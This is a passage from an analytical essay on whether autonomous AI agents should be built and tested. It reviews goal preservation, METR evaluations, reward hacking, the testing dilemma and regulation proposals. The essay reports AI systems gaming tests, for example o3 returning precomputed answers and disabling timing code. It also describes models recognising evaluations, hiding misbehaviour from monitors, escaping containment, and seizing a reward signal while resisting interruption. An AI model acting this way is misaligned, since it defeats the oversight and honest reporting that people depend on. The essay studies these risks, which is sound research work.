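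Dennis disagrees with Totschnig on two points. She doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal, because most people would consider an AI autonomous if it always served the good of humanity but took up and dropped lesser goals as circumstances required. She also questions his tendency to treat values as something an AI finds for itself, since designers already build values in. One example is an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target under the laws of war. If people could specify their values accurately and make them permanent in an AI, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly, though Dennis doesn't suggest that anyone knows how to do this.

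A more recent paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), supports her doubts about utility functions by arguing that the many values implicit in human texts cannot be reduced to a single one. The finality argument is therefore a poor literal description of a language model. But an agent can protect its values without having a utility function. For example, a person with muddled values would still refuse a pill that made him want to commit murder.

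Totschnig accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a version of today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), who edits Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, asks whether it makes any more sense to picture it as a version of ourselves.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) is the most direct later challenge to the finality argument. It argues that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational, because the goal is then no longer its own and it never fails to pursue a goal it has. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows her choice will prevent one.

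The critic seems right about Marian, at least as most people would imagine her. But the exchange exposes an assumption in step 2. Let *V*<sub>0</sub> be the agent's goal when it decides, *V*<sub>t</sub> its goal at a later time *t*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> the state of the world at *t*. An agent that maximises the expected sum of *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal. If it instead maximises the expected sum of *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>), it judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then and, as another participant noted, would do best to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

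Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he doesn't predict what AI systems will do. His paper therefore gives little reason to change what we should expect of an agent that judges the future by its present goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and still found a bias towards preserving those desires, though this is much weaker than the claim that an agent would never change them.

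### When the forest becomes unclear

So far the forest agent has known what a forest is. Suppose it thinks of the forest as the trees inside a line on a map, and then learns that the pines there reproduce only after a fire and that within a century the climate inside the line will be too warm for them, although the same mix of species could live further up the valley. The agent can put out every fire to protect the present trees, let some areas burn so that new trees can grow, or carry seed uphill, which saves the community of species but abandons the place. Its instruction was to protect "the forest", so it has to decide what the forest is before it can choose among these options.

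*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. A goal defined in terms of the old model may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles and valuing it accordingly. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers a fifth. A computer search for the best match paired the ends with the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The goal survived because only the right-hand end had any value.

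The forest is a harder case. Suppose the old model had only two states, "standing", worth 1, and "gone", worth 0. The value of each new outcome is then the probability that it counts as "standing". The invented numbers below show how much these values depend on how the new outcomes are matched to the old states.

| Outcome in the new model | Value if "forest" means these trees | Value if "forest" means this community of species |
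|---|---|---|
| Old trees preserved, no fires | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Burnt areas growing back | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Species moved uphill | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With one matching the agent puts out fires, and with the other it carries seed uphill. The old goal doesn't determine which matching is correct, because it gives values only to states in the old model. Step 2 of the finality argument doesn't help here. Under De Blanc's method, the agent would use the matching that best preserves the structure of the two models, but this may not be what people meant, and he calls the method ad hoc.

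A defender of the finality argument would say that the agent is working out what its goal requires rather than changing it. Bostrom allows for this, noting in a footnote that an agent with a new ontology might re-express its goal to fit. The agent would still refuse the timber company's offer, and it would presumably also defend its reading of the goal once it had settled on one.

Totschnig would expect much the same behaviour but call it full autonomy. If he is right about validity, the agent might also ask why the forest deserves protection. If it concluded that what matters is the variety of living things, it might leave the forest to the loggers and protect a marsh with more species.

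According to Dennis, the outcome depends on how people built the agent. If its designers put a fixed value, such as biodiversity, above the goal of protecting the forest, moving to the marsh would be what they had asked for. Without such a value, the agent might keep putting out fires. Its concept of a forest might also change as it learned, without the agent deciding to change it.

Both sides can therefore accept that the agent's behaviour may change when its concept becomes unclear. The marsh tests their disagreement better, because an agent whose final goal was the forest should not leave it.

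### What follows for testing agents

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent could do enormous damage before it reconsidered its goal, and the new goal might be no better for people. Dennis concludes more narrowly that choosing an AI's goal carefully may not guarantee good behaviour if the AI can later change it. Häggström, using a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If it could settle at only some of them, developers would need to find out which starting goals lead to acceptable ones.

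Neither Totschnig nor Dennis discusses testing before deployment, but their dispute matters for it. If agents keep their final goals, a test that correctly identifies an agent's goal today is good evidence of its goal years from now. Whether a test can identify the goal of an agent that plans around the test is a separate problem. Testing before deployment would also be urgent, because an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction.

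If learning can change an agent's goal, a test that finds no problem becomes less reliable over time. For illustration, if each major revision of an agent's world model had a 5% chance of changing its goal, the tested goal would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten revisions (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Testers would need to repeat their tests after retraining or long use, and to study how goals change. They could give an agent facts that undermine one of its concepts, then record how it reinterprets the concept, whether it consults anyone and whether copies of it choose the same interpretation. They could begin with existing agents, without building more autonomous ones.

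Researchers have measured a simpler kind of change, called goal drift, in which an agent strays from its assigned goal during a task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every model tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long task and was under pressure to pursue something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents, told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, resisted such pressure well, but often drifted when they took over from weaker agents that had already done so. Such drift differs from both the reflective revision that Totschnig describes and the deliberate goal-keeping that Bostrom expected, but it means that an agent that passes a test from a fresh start may fail when it inherits another agent's unfinished work.

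*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that the risk of deception is currently limited because agents can't stick to a goal over long tasks. As agents get better at keeping their goals, tests of those goals should become better guides to later behaviour, but any wrong goal that a test misses will also last longer.

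## Theoretical arguments for studying autonomous agents early

Studying agents early might lower existential risk, but it might also bring dangerous agents sooner. Two of the fullest arguments that the benefit outweighs the risk came in 2023 from ARC Evals, the small team that later became METR. Beth Barnes led the team. Paul Christiano headed its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and had encouraged the team to test language-model agents, so he was not a neutral judge of whether such testing was a good idea. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious for all his arguments to support the same conclusion, but said he had backed the team because he already found the arguments convincing.

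### Mistaken confidence and pressure from rivals

In a 2023 talk, Barnes argued that few people would deliberately build an AI that destroyed humanity. More likely, the developers would wrongly believe the system was safe, or they would know it was risky but expect a rival to do something just as dangerous. She thought good tests could help in both cases. A test can correct a mistaken belief before anyone acts on it. A precise test can also trigger safeguards that companies have promised in advance to add once a model crosses a given threshold. A company that thinks the threshold is far off loses little by promising, so people who disagree about the danger can still sign the same agreement.

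Her team imagined catastrophes, asked what a model would have to be able to do to cause one, and then tested for that. They chose autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help, because many of their scenarios included a stage at which the model spread and became hard to shut down. The models of the time were far from able to do this. In one trial, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 searched a file, got a blank result and then summarized matches it had not found.

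Barnes said the team considered such models safe only because they were incapable. The models did not refuse to try. She expected harder questions once safety depended on a model refusing, since it might be behaving well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. Her threshold also left out some dangers, such as a model that couldn't run a server but could help someone make a biological weapon.

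Barnes's argument depends on measuring ability well enough to rule out danger, which has become harder. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these figures. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than Barnes had hoped a test would provide.

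Barnes also worried about doing harm. If her team published a score for a dangerous ability, somebody might try to raise that score. She called people "absurd danger monkeys". She planned an oversight board of people with no stake in the project, and by default the team would not publish the abilities or techniques it discovered.

### Christiano's case for publishing more

Christiano wanted the team to be considerably more open about test tasks, results, and what agents do well and badly. He also wanted it to share small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

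Christiano's main argument was that catastrophe is more likely when people are taken by surprise. Companies decide how carefully to guard a model by estimating what a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates its model will protect it too little. Even a developer who means to be cautious may wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use or get around human control. Governments react mostly to what AI can visibly do. Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk "by tens of percent".

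The same information also attracts investment and shows researchers what to fix. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as these downsides. No data support the ratio, but he gave reasons to think the downsides are small. The people pushing hardest for faster progress work with the models every day and already know what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Withholding an idea also may not delay it much. Several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, within two months of GPT-3's release.

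Christiano's point about outsiders is the most persuasive of these, but it supports publishing measurements much more strongly than publishing the design improvements that he was also willing to share. A legislator can use the news that an agent has learned to copy itself to a new server, but only people building agents can use the prompts and software that made this possible.

Some readers sympathetic to Christiano suggested limits. One feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of danger, and proposed publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. The team had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Another reader thought the added risk depended on what people would try anyway. If hobbyists are about to give a new model a destructive goal to see what happens, trying it first under controlled conditions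 adds little risk, but building a better agent than anyone else would have built does add risk.

Openness also depends on the companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Using up the overhang

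Christiano's most unusual argument is that speeding up the development of agents now may slow it down later. In 2023, AI companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, they were leaving a capability overhang, a gap between what existing models did and what they could do with better agent design. A small investment could close such a gap suddenly, and this might happen when the underlying models were much more powerful. Early work on agents would make the easy improvements before then.

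If work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day, society loses a day to prepare. It regains *r* days later, when progress is slower than it would have been because the easy improvements have already been made. If each of those later days is worth *v* of today's, the net gain is *r* × *v* − 1 of today's days.

Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that *v* was about 2, and in many cases much more. He expected that by then far more people would be working on safety and could study systems that more closely resembled the dangerous ones.

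| Days given back later (*r*) | Net gain if a later day is worth 2 of today's | Value of a later day needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 days | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 days | about 1.1 |

With Christiano's own central guesses, the speed-up does neither good nor harm on net, but a modest change in either number would make it do one or the other. For example, if a later day were worth 4 of today's, which he might well have accepted for policy work, an *r* of 0.5 would give a net gain of one day.

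Some evidence could narrow down *r*. Researchers could run a 2023 model with the best agent software of 2026 and measure how much more it can do, which would show how large the overhang was. They could also check whether developers still use the early improvements. If new training methods have made those improvements obsolete, the early work saved nobody any effort and *r* was close to zero. One commenter pointed out that *r* could be even lower, because people who practise building agents now will build them faster from stronger models later.

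Christiano's reasoning also implies that *r* changes over time. He noted that *r* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, since speeding everything up by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. It should be above zero where investment is low and can easily grow, and below zero where investment is already high. Agents were arguably neglected in 2023 but are now a main product of the largest AI companies, so his reasoning supports using up the overhang less strongly today than it did then.

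The value of *v* depends on whether people would use the later time well. It would help to know how many useful safety findings required studying a highly capable model, and how quickly governments have acted after a jump in AI abilities. Later days would be worth less than Christiano supposed if they fell during a race in which nobody stopped to apply what researchers had learned. Another commenter observed that the calculation also leaves out the chance that the next jump in ability is itself the catastrophe. Under Christiano's central figures, the benefits of the speed-up only equal its harms, so even a small added chance of catastrophe would make it harmful.

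Christiano tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents would be good on balance, but he strongly discouraged people from pursuing it deliberately. He thought it was a very inefficient way to improve safety, because ordinary developers were already looking for the same improvements. He used the overhang mainly to argue that publishing test results does less harm than critics feared. He agreed with a reader that someone who rejects the whole calculation can still favour publication for the sake of better understanding.

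### Are agents safer when people can read their steps?

Christiano also believed that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In early agents such as Auto-GPT, ordinary software, called scaffolding, prompted a language model to divide a goal into steps and then carry out each one. Every prompt and answer was text, so if such an agent were organising a conference, a supervisor could read its shortlist of venues, budget and draft invitation before it sent anything. A more powerful model might instead do all the planning internally and produce only the invitation.

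He expected that, of two equally capable agents, one built from a weak model with good scaffolding would be safer than one that relies on a strong model. People can inspect more of the first agent's work, and its weaker model is less able to plan a deception on its own. His claim doesn't imply that adding scaffolding to a given model makes it safer, since the scaffolding also makes it more capable.

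A commenter replied that the readable steps would not last. He expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, and the agents to learn to plan internally. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop. He also thought that scaffolding added little to what a well-chosen prompt could achieve. Another reader countered with Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft much better with its elaborate scaffolding than without it.

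Christiano offered to bet on the outcome. He expected the advantage of written reasoning and tools over immediate answers to keep growing. He thought end-to-end training would make agents only marginally more capable, and that even agents trained this way would keep breaking tasks into steps that people could follow, at least on the surface.

He was right that written reasoning and tools would matter more and more. But reinforcement learning became far more important than he expected, and developers now use it widely to train agents that use tools. Its effect on safety was also much closer to what his critic feared, as documented cases of reward hacking show.

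### An estimate of how much language agents help

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) quantifies the argument for readable agents. It describes a "language agent" as a language model connected to files that record its beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. One example is Sam Moore, an agent in a simulated town called Smallville, who wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and has the whole town discussing his chances by evening. Anyone can learn his goals by reading his files.

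Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design makes it easier to give an AI the right goal. Researchers tried to train a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A user can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its language model would not interpret that as a request to flip the brick. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. A language agent would treat keys only as a means of opening chests. If a language agent formed a dangerous plan, people could read the plan and stop the agent.

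Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then adjusted Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that AI permanently disempowers humanity if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). They reduced three of the four probabilities that Carlsmith had multiplied, first by large amounts and then by smaller ones.

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
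|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall risk | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The arithmetic is correct, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions to illustrate their judgement and did not derive them from evidence. They meant their estimates to include the chance that developers choose some other design, so their lowest figure, 0.05%, requires near-certainty about what developers will build. If systems of another design kept Carlsmith's 10% risk, a 1-in-200 chance that they prevailed would contribute the entire 0.05%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that reinforcement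 learning might do better at tasks that call for know-how or experiment, and that this would attract investment. A reader of the forum version had a similar worry about competitiveness, because people plan using knowledge they have never put into words, while a language agent would have only what was in its files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer to the fear that the underlying model might pursue its own goals is less convincing now than when they published it. They argued that the model would not know that its answers were driving an agent, and that it could not carry out a long plan in secret because it could store the plan only in files that people can read. A commenter objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained this way and left to act on its own was not a language agent in their sense. This is a fair defence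 of the paper, but it means that the paper's conclusion may not apply to the agents people now use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which it was being evaluated, and OpenAI disclosed incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

The philosopher Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024. He argued that if language agents are easier to control, they are also easier for criminals and oppressive governments to control. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum had listed harms, such as expanded surveillance, that would probably happen anyway, and had left out the catastrophe that better control is meant to prevent. Kirk-Giannini is right that the comparison should depend on how much difference better control makes to each outcome, but he does not carry it out, so his reply leaves open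 whether the extra misuse would outweigh the gain.

The paper recommends more research into what language agents can do and more support for developing them, but only for people who are going to invest in agents anyway. It ends by acknowledging that the safest course may be not to develop agents at all.

### A forecast about reward hacking

In 2023 Christiano wrote that language-model agents might reach human-level usefulness "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking". He reasoned that an agent of the time chose each step by predicting what a person would approve of. Nobody had trained it to maximise a score, so its training hadn't rewarded cheating. A reader doubted this at the time, suggesting that if developers used one model to grade another's proposed actions, the graded model might learn to exploit the grader.

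Serious reward hacking appeared within two years. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of calculating it. The model also disabled part of the timing system, so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the scoring code, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run.

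These results also undermine the Lego brick argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that a model that understands an instruction will try to follow it. After o3 planned the trick with the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. In a separate task, asking the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although it may have recognised that the situation was artificial.

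Evidence from 2026 is more varied. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning was associated with substantially higher rates. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *SpecBench* (2026) found that cheating increases with the size of a programming task. More capable models cheated less in its tests, but they still cheated. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models METR has tested, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model run with METR's standard agent software.

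Christiano's forecast therefore looks wrong, largely because developers changed how they trained agents, as his critic had expected. By 2026, reward hacking was common enough that METR could not tell whether a model's time horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests to prevent surprises. The forecast could be defended by counting reward hacking as serious only when it causes great harm, and METR did describe the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, but that definition leaves out the problem with testing. The forecast was a reasonable description of the agents of early 2023, but a safety argument about one kind of agent can quickly stop applying to the next.

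### How much of the readability is left

Even so, Christiano was right that reinforcement learning would leave agents working in steps that people could often follow. The reasoning that o3 wrote before acting was terse and often not in full sentences, but METR's reviewers could follow it well enough to recognise the cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating cases included a written rationale.

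Readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects what leads the model to act. METR argued in 2025 that AI reasoning should be both legible and faithful, and it can be one without the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an experiment in which two early models gave plausible reasons for an answer that a hint in the prompt had suggested, without mentioning the hint. They found no such effect when they tried to repeat the experiment with GPT-4, and regarded the problem as minor. An agent that had learned to hide its reasons would be more serious, and developers could produce one by accident. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it planning to cheat, it may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor does not notice. METR's 2025 report suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead of punishing the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives this approach some support, reporting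 that simple changes to make its tasks harder to exploit cut cheating by about 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

The scaffolding of 2023 agents made their steps readable, but readability now depends much more on how developers choose to train their models. METR saw it as a good sign that OpenAI had avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning. It also took some comfort from the model's obvious misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This is only moderately reassuring, since a model might hide its most dangerous tendencies more carefully than others.

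METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A critic could fairly object that no result would then be good news. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehavior, which METR says traditional testing before deployment cannot provide.

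## Theoretical arguments against studying autonomous agents by building them

METR's worry, that a well-behaved model may only have learned to avoid detection, is part of a broader case against this research. Some critics argue that nobody could safely find out what a sufficiently capable agent would do, so nobody should build one. Others argue that autonomy harms users, that safer projects need the same money and talent, or that the research resembles biologists' disputed practice of making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. All of these arguments are stronger against building new agents than against measuring existing ones.

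### A test that is either dangerous or uninformative

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, set out the problem with testing in three pages of the journal *Science*. They were writing about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time. Suppose a company wants to know whether such an agent would escape human control if it could. The testers face a dilemma:

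1. The test either gives the agent a real chance to escape or it doesn't.
2. If the chance is real, the agent may take it, and the test causes the disaster it should have prevented.
3. If the chance is fake, a capable enough agent may notice. It then has a reason to behave well whatever its goal, because the company will release it only if it passes.
4. A pass therefore fits a dangerous agent as well as a safe one.

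For example, testers might leave a password in a file to see whether the agent uses it. If the password opens a real bank's server, the agent can break into the bank. If the server is a copy, the agent may notice signs that it is fake, such as customer records with no payments before last Tuesday.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, expanded on this in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He said that tricking agents would work for a while and researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing this, but that none of those papers would be relevant to the first agent that saw through the trick.

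Cohen also explained why he expects such an agent to have an incentive to escape. A system trained by reinforcement learning learns what to aim for from a reward signal. If it is good at forming hypotheses, it will consider that it could get high reward by taking over whatever delivers the signal, and it will try this if it has little to lose by trying. Once it controlled the signal, its main remaining incentive would be to stop anyone from interrupting it. It could always make an interruption slightly less likely by using more resources.

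This conclusion depends on the agent pursuing reward for its own sake, which trained models may not do. Cohen himself said that the language models of 2024 got most of their strength from imitating human text. But the dilemma arises for any agent that might have a wrong goal and can recognise a test, even if it doesn't pursue reward for its own sake.

The article's main proposal is that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents (LTPAs), as quoted in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked. Governments would also control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make LTPAs safe. He accepts that some LTPAs would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but he doesn't think anyone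 knows how to identify them.

### How much a passed test is worth

The dilemma holds exactly only for an agent that always recognises a test. Suppose the testers initially think the agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe agent always passes, while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability *r*. If the agent passes, the probability that it is dangerous is *r* / (1 + *r*).

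| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises the test (*r*) | Chance that an agent that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 50% |

A pass is weaker evidence of safety as *r* rises, and at *r* = 1 it is no evidence at all. Any failure still shows that the agent is dangerous, because in this simple model only dangerous agents fail. Tests of a capable agent can therefore reveal danger even when they can no longer establish safety. Anyone who relies on a pass also needs to estimate *r*, which is hard when the agent may hide its suspicions.

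*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that tests which ignore strategic behaviour will probably become uninformative, and recommends using game theory to check the reasoning behind tests. Some simple reasoning of this kind favours the testers, because an agent that can't tell real chances to misbehave from fake ones has to treat them alike. If it holds back whenever it might be in a test, it will also hold back in use. But the agent may find a signal that no tester can fake. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives the example of an agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which it expects to be in the real world.

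Testers can also try to give an agent a reason to act now rather than wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent trying to preserve itself might act against people, even if it was unlikely to succeed, if it knew that a new version was about to replace it. Developers could stage this situation to reveal hidden goals, though the paper warns that they should do so extremely carefully and in a sealed environment. They wouldn't need to deceive the agent, since companies really do replace their models. The agent might still hide its goals if it expected its successor to share them.

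### Weaker agents and the search for a line

One reply to the dilemma is to test agents too weak to escape. Cohen is right that good behaviour in these agents is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. But the tests can also show at what level of ability models start to recognise that they are being tested, whether a sealed environment has security flaws, and whether a monitor notices an agent that tries to get out. Developers could use these findings to decide when to stop trusting a passed test.

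The ban itself requires such measurements, because an inspector could not otherwise check whether an agent is "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating how much computing power it would take to train an agent with those abilities. When the interviewer asked for a number, Cohen mentioned thresholds from "10 to the 20 something" to perhaps "10 to the 30 something" operations, a range of around ten orders of magnitude. He called the method rough and crude.

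Osogami objects to limits on training compute because they ignore the computation an agent does while running, which provides much of its ability to plan. Limiting that computation doesn't work well either, because one agent can store results for another to use later. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would allow *T* actions once there was enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carried very low existential risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter runs.

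This limit is enforceable and would slow the growth of autonomy, as Osogami intends. But the evidence for each extension comes from watching agents, so the same dilemma applies. If a harmful plan takes 5,000 actions, a perfect record at 4,999 doesn't show that the next extension is safe. An agent that knew the limit was rising could also wait until it was high enough to carry out such a plan. Actions are also hard to count, since "run this script" is one action even if the script does ten thousand things. Osogami answers that an agent with such open-ended actions isn't fit for deployment, but that would exclude many ordinary coding agents.

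So the dilemma is a good reason not to build an agent that can both escape and recognise tests, but it is a weak argument against testing agents that already exist. Testing them is not necessarily safe, however. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that had already escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

### Risk and the control that people give up

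Mitchell and colleagues base their objection to full autonomy on how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. Their reasons have little to do with tests or superhuman planners. They identified the values from statements about agents in product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, then asked how the benefits and risks for each value change as a system moves up their five levels of autonomy.

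The paper's own ratings associate more autonomy with both benefits and risks for five of the values: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For the other nine, including safety, security and privacy, they list only increased risk. An inaccurate model that only drafts text produces a bad draft, but in a multi-step agent one error leads to another, and at the highest level of autonomy nothing limits how far the result can stray from what the user wanted. Trust makes this worse, because people who rely on a system that is usually right stop checking it.

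These are judgements rather than measurements, and some are doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but they also write that even the simplest chatbot carries them. In most of the entries, risk rises steadily with autonomy, which is a reason to want less autonomy at every level rather than to draw the line at the top one. Security is the exception, and it is the best support in the paper for singling out full autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open routes that nobody thought to block.

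Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. The mistake was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. This example supports keeping people in charge of weapons, but it doesn't show whether engineers should have studied how the warning system failed.

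The paper also doesn't discuss research prototypes separately. Most of the harms it lists require a user with something to lose, such as a bank account that an agent could drain or a phone full of private conversations. A prototype on a sealed computer with invented customers can't cause these harms. The security argument still applies to such a prototype, because an agent that can write unforeseen code may find an unforeseen way out of the computer. A successful prototype may also become a product with real users.

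The paper still allows some research, since its stricter definition of full autonomy doesn't cover an agent that stays inside a sealed computer. Mitchell and colleagues also call for new methods to verify that agents can't override the limits people set, and testing such a method requires an agent that tries to override them.

### Arguments for full autonomy and the replies to them

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) defines the term more strictly. On its scale, a system first achieves set objectives, then adapts to changes in its surroundings, and finally develops its own objectives. A fully autonomous AI has reached the last stage and has no responsible human oversight. This is close to Totschnig's meaning, and the paper cites him for the claim that an AI could change its goal.

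They give 12 arguments against such systems, beginning with the threat to humanity's existence. Several of the others concern AI in general. Biased facial recognition and job losses from automation occurred without any machine choosing its own objectives. They also cite figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which counted fewer than 100 AI incidents in the press for over seven years and then a jump to more than 600 from February 2023. The jump provides very little evidence about autonomy, because it came a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, a chatbot that responded only to prompts, and could reflect wider use and more press attention as well as more danger.

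Their replies to six arguments on the other side are more useful.

| Argument for full autonomy | Reply from Adewumi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Removing people from the process would speed up progress | People would become redundant and lose their sense of value |
| Developers can make AI friendly from the start | They already try, and their training methods produce reward hacking and flattery |
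| Laws and company safety rules will manage the risk | These are worthwhile but guarantee nothing, as recent misbehaviour shows |
| Agents can adapt their behaviour to help people reach their goals | An agent that can change its own goal may stop helping |
| A truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical | People are autonomous, and many behave unethically |
| AI can't become fully autonomous, so there is no cause for concern | An AI could reconsider its goal, and recent tests suggest that this is possible |

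The last reply is the weakest. The paper says that the models in these tests tried to disable oversight when researchers "strongly nudged" them to pursue a goal. Such a model is pursuing someone else's objective too hard, which is worrying but belongs at the bottom of the scale. The fifth reply is better. Philosophers who think full autonomy includes morality are using "autonomous" in Kant's sense, and a developer can't make a system moral by giving it more freedom.

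None of the six arguments is that building such a system early would teach people how to control later ones, so Adewumi and colleagues never directly answer the case for this research. They also recommend some of it, including real-time monitoring and adversarial tests that look for manipulative reasoning. A system in a closely supervised experiment wouldn't count as fully autonomous under their definition. But the dilemma about testing suggests that, above some level of ability, people could not closely supervise a system that chose its own objectives.

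### Building a predictor instead

Research on agents might be a poor use of scarce effort even if it is safe and informative. Bengio puts this view most plainly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, including some he trained.

Bengio's alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. It resembles the older proposal for tool AI, but its training is meant to keep goals from forming inside the model. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to increase intelligence while restricting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work.

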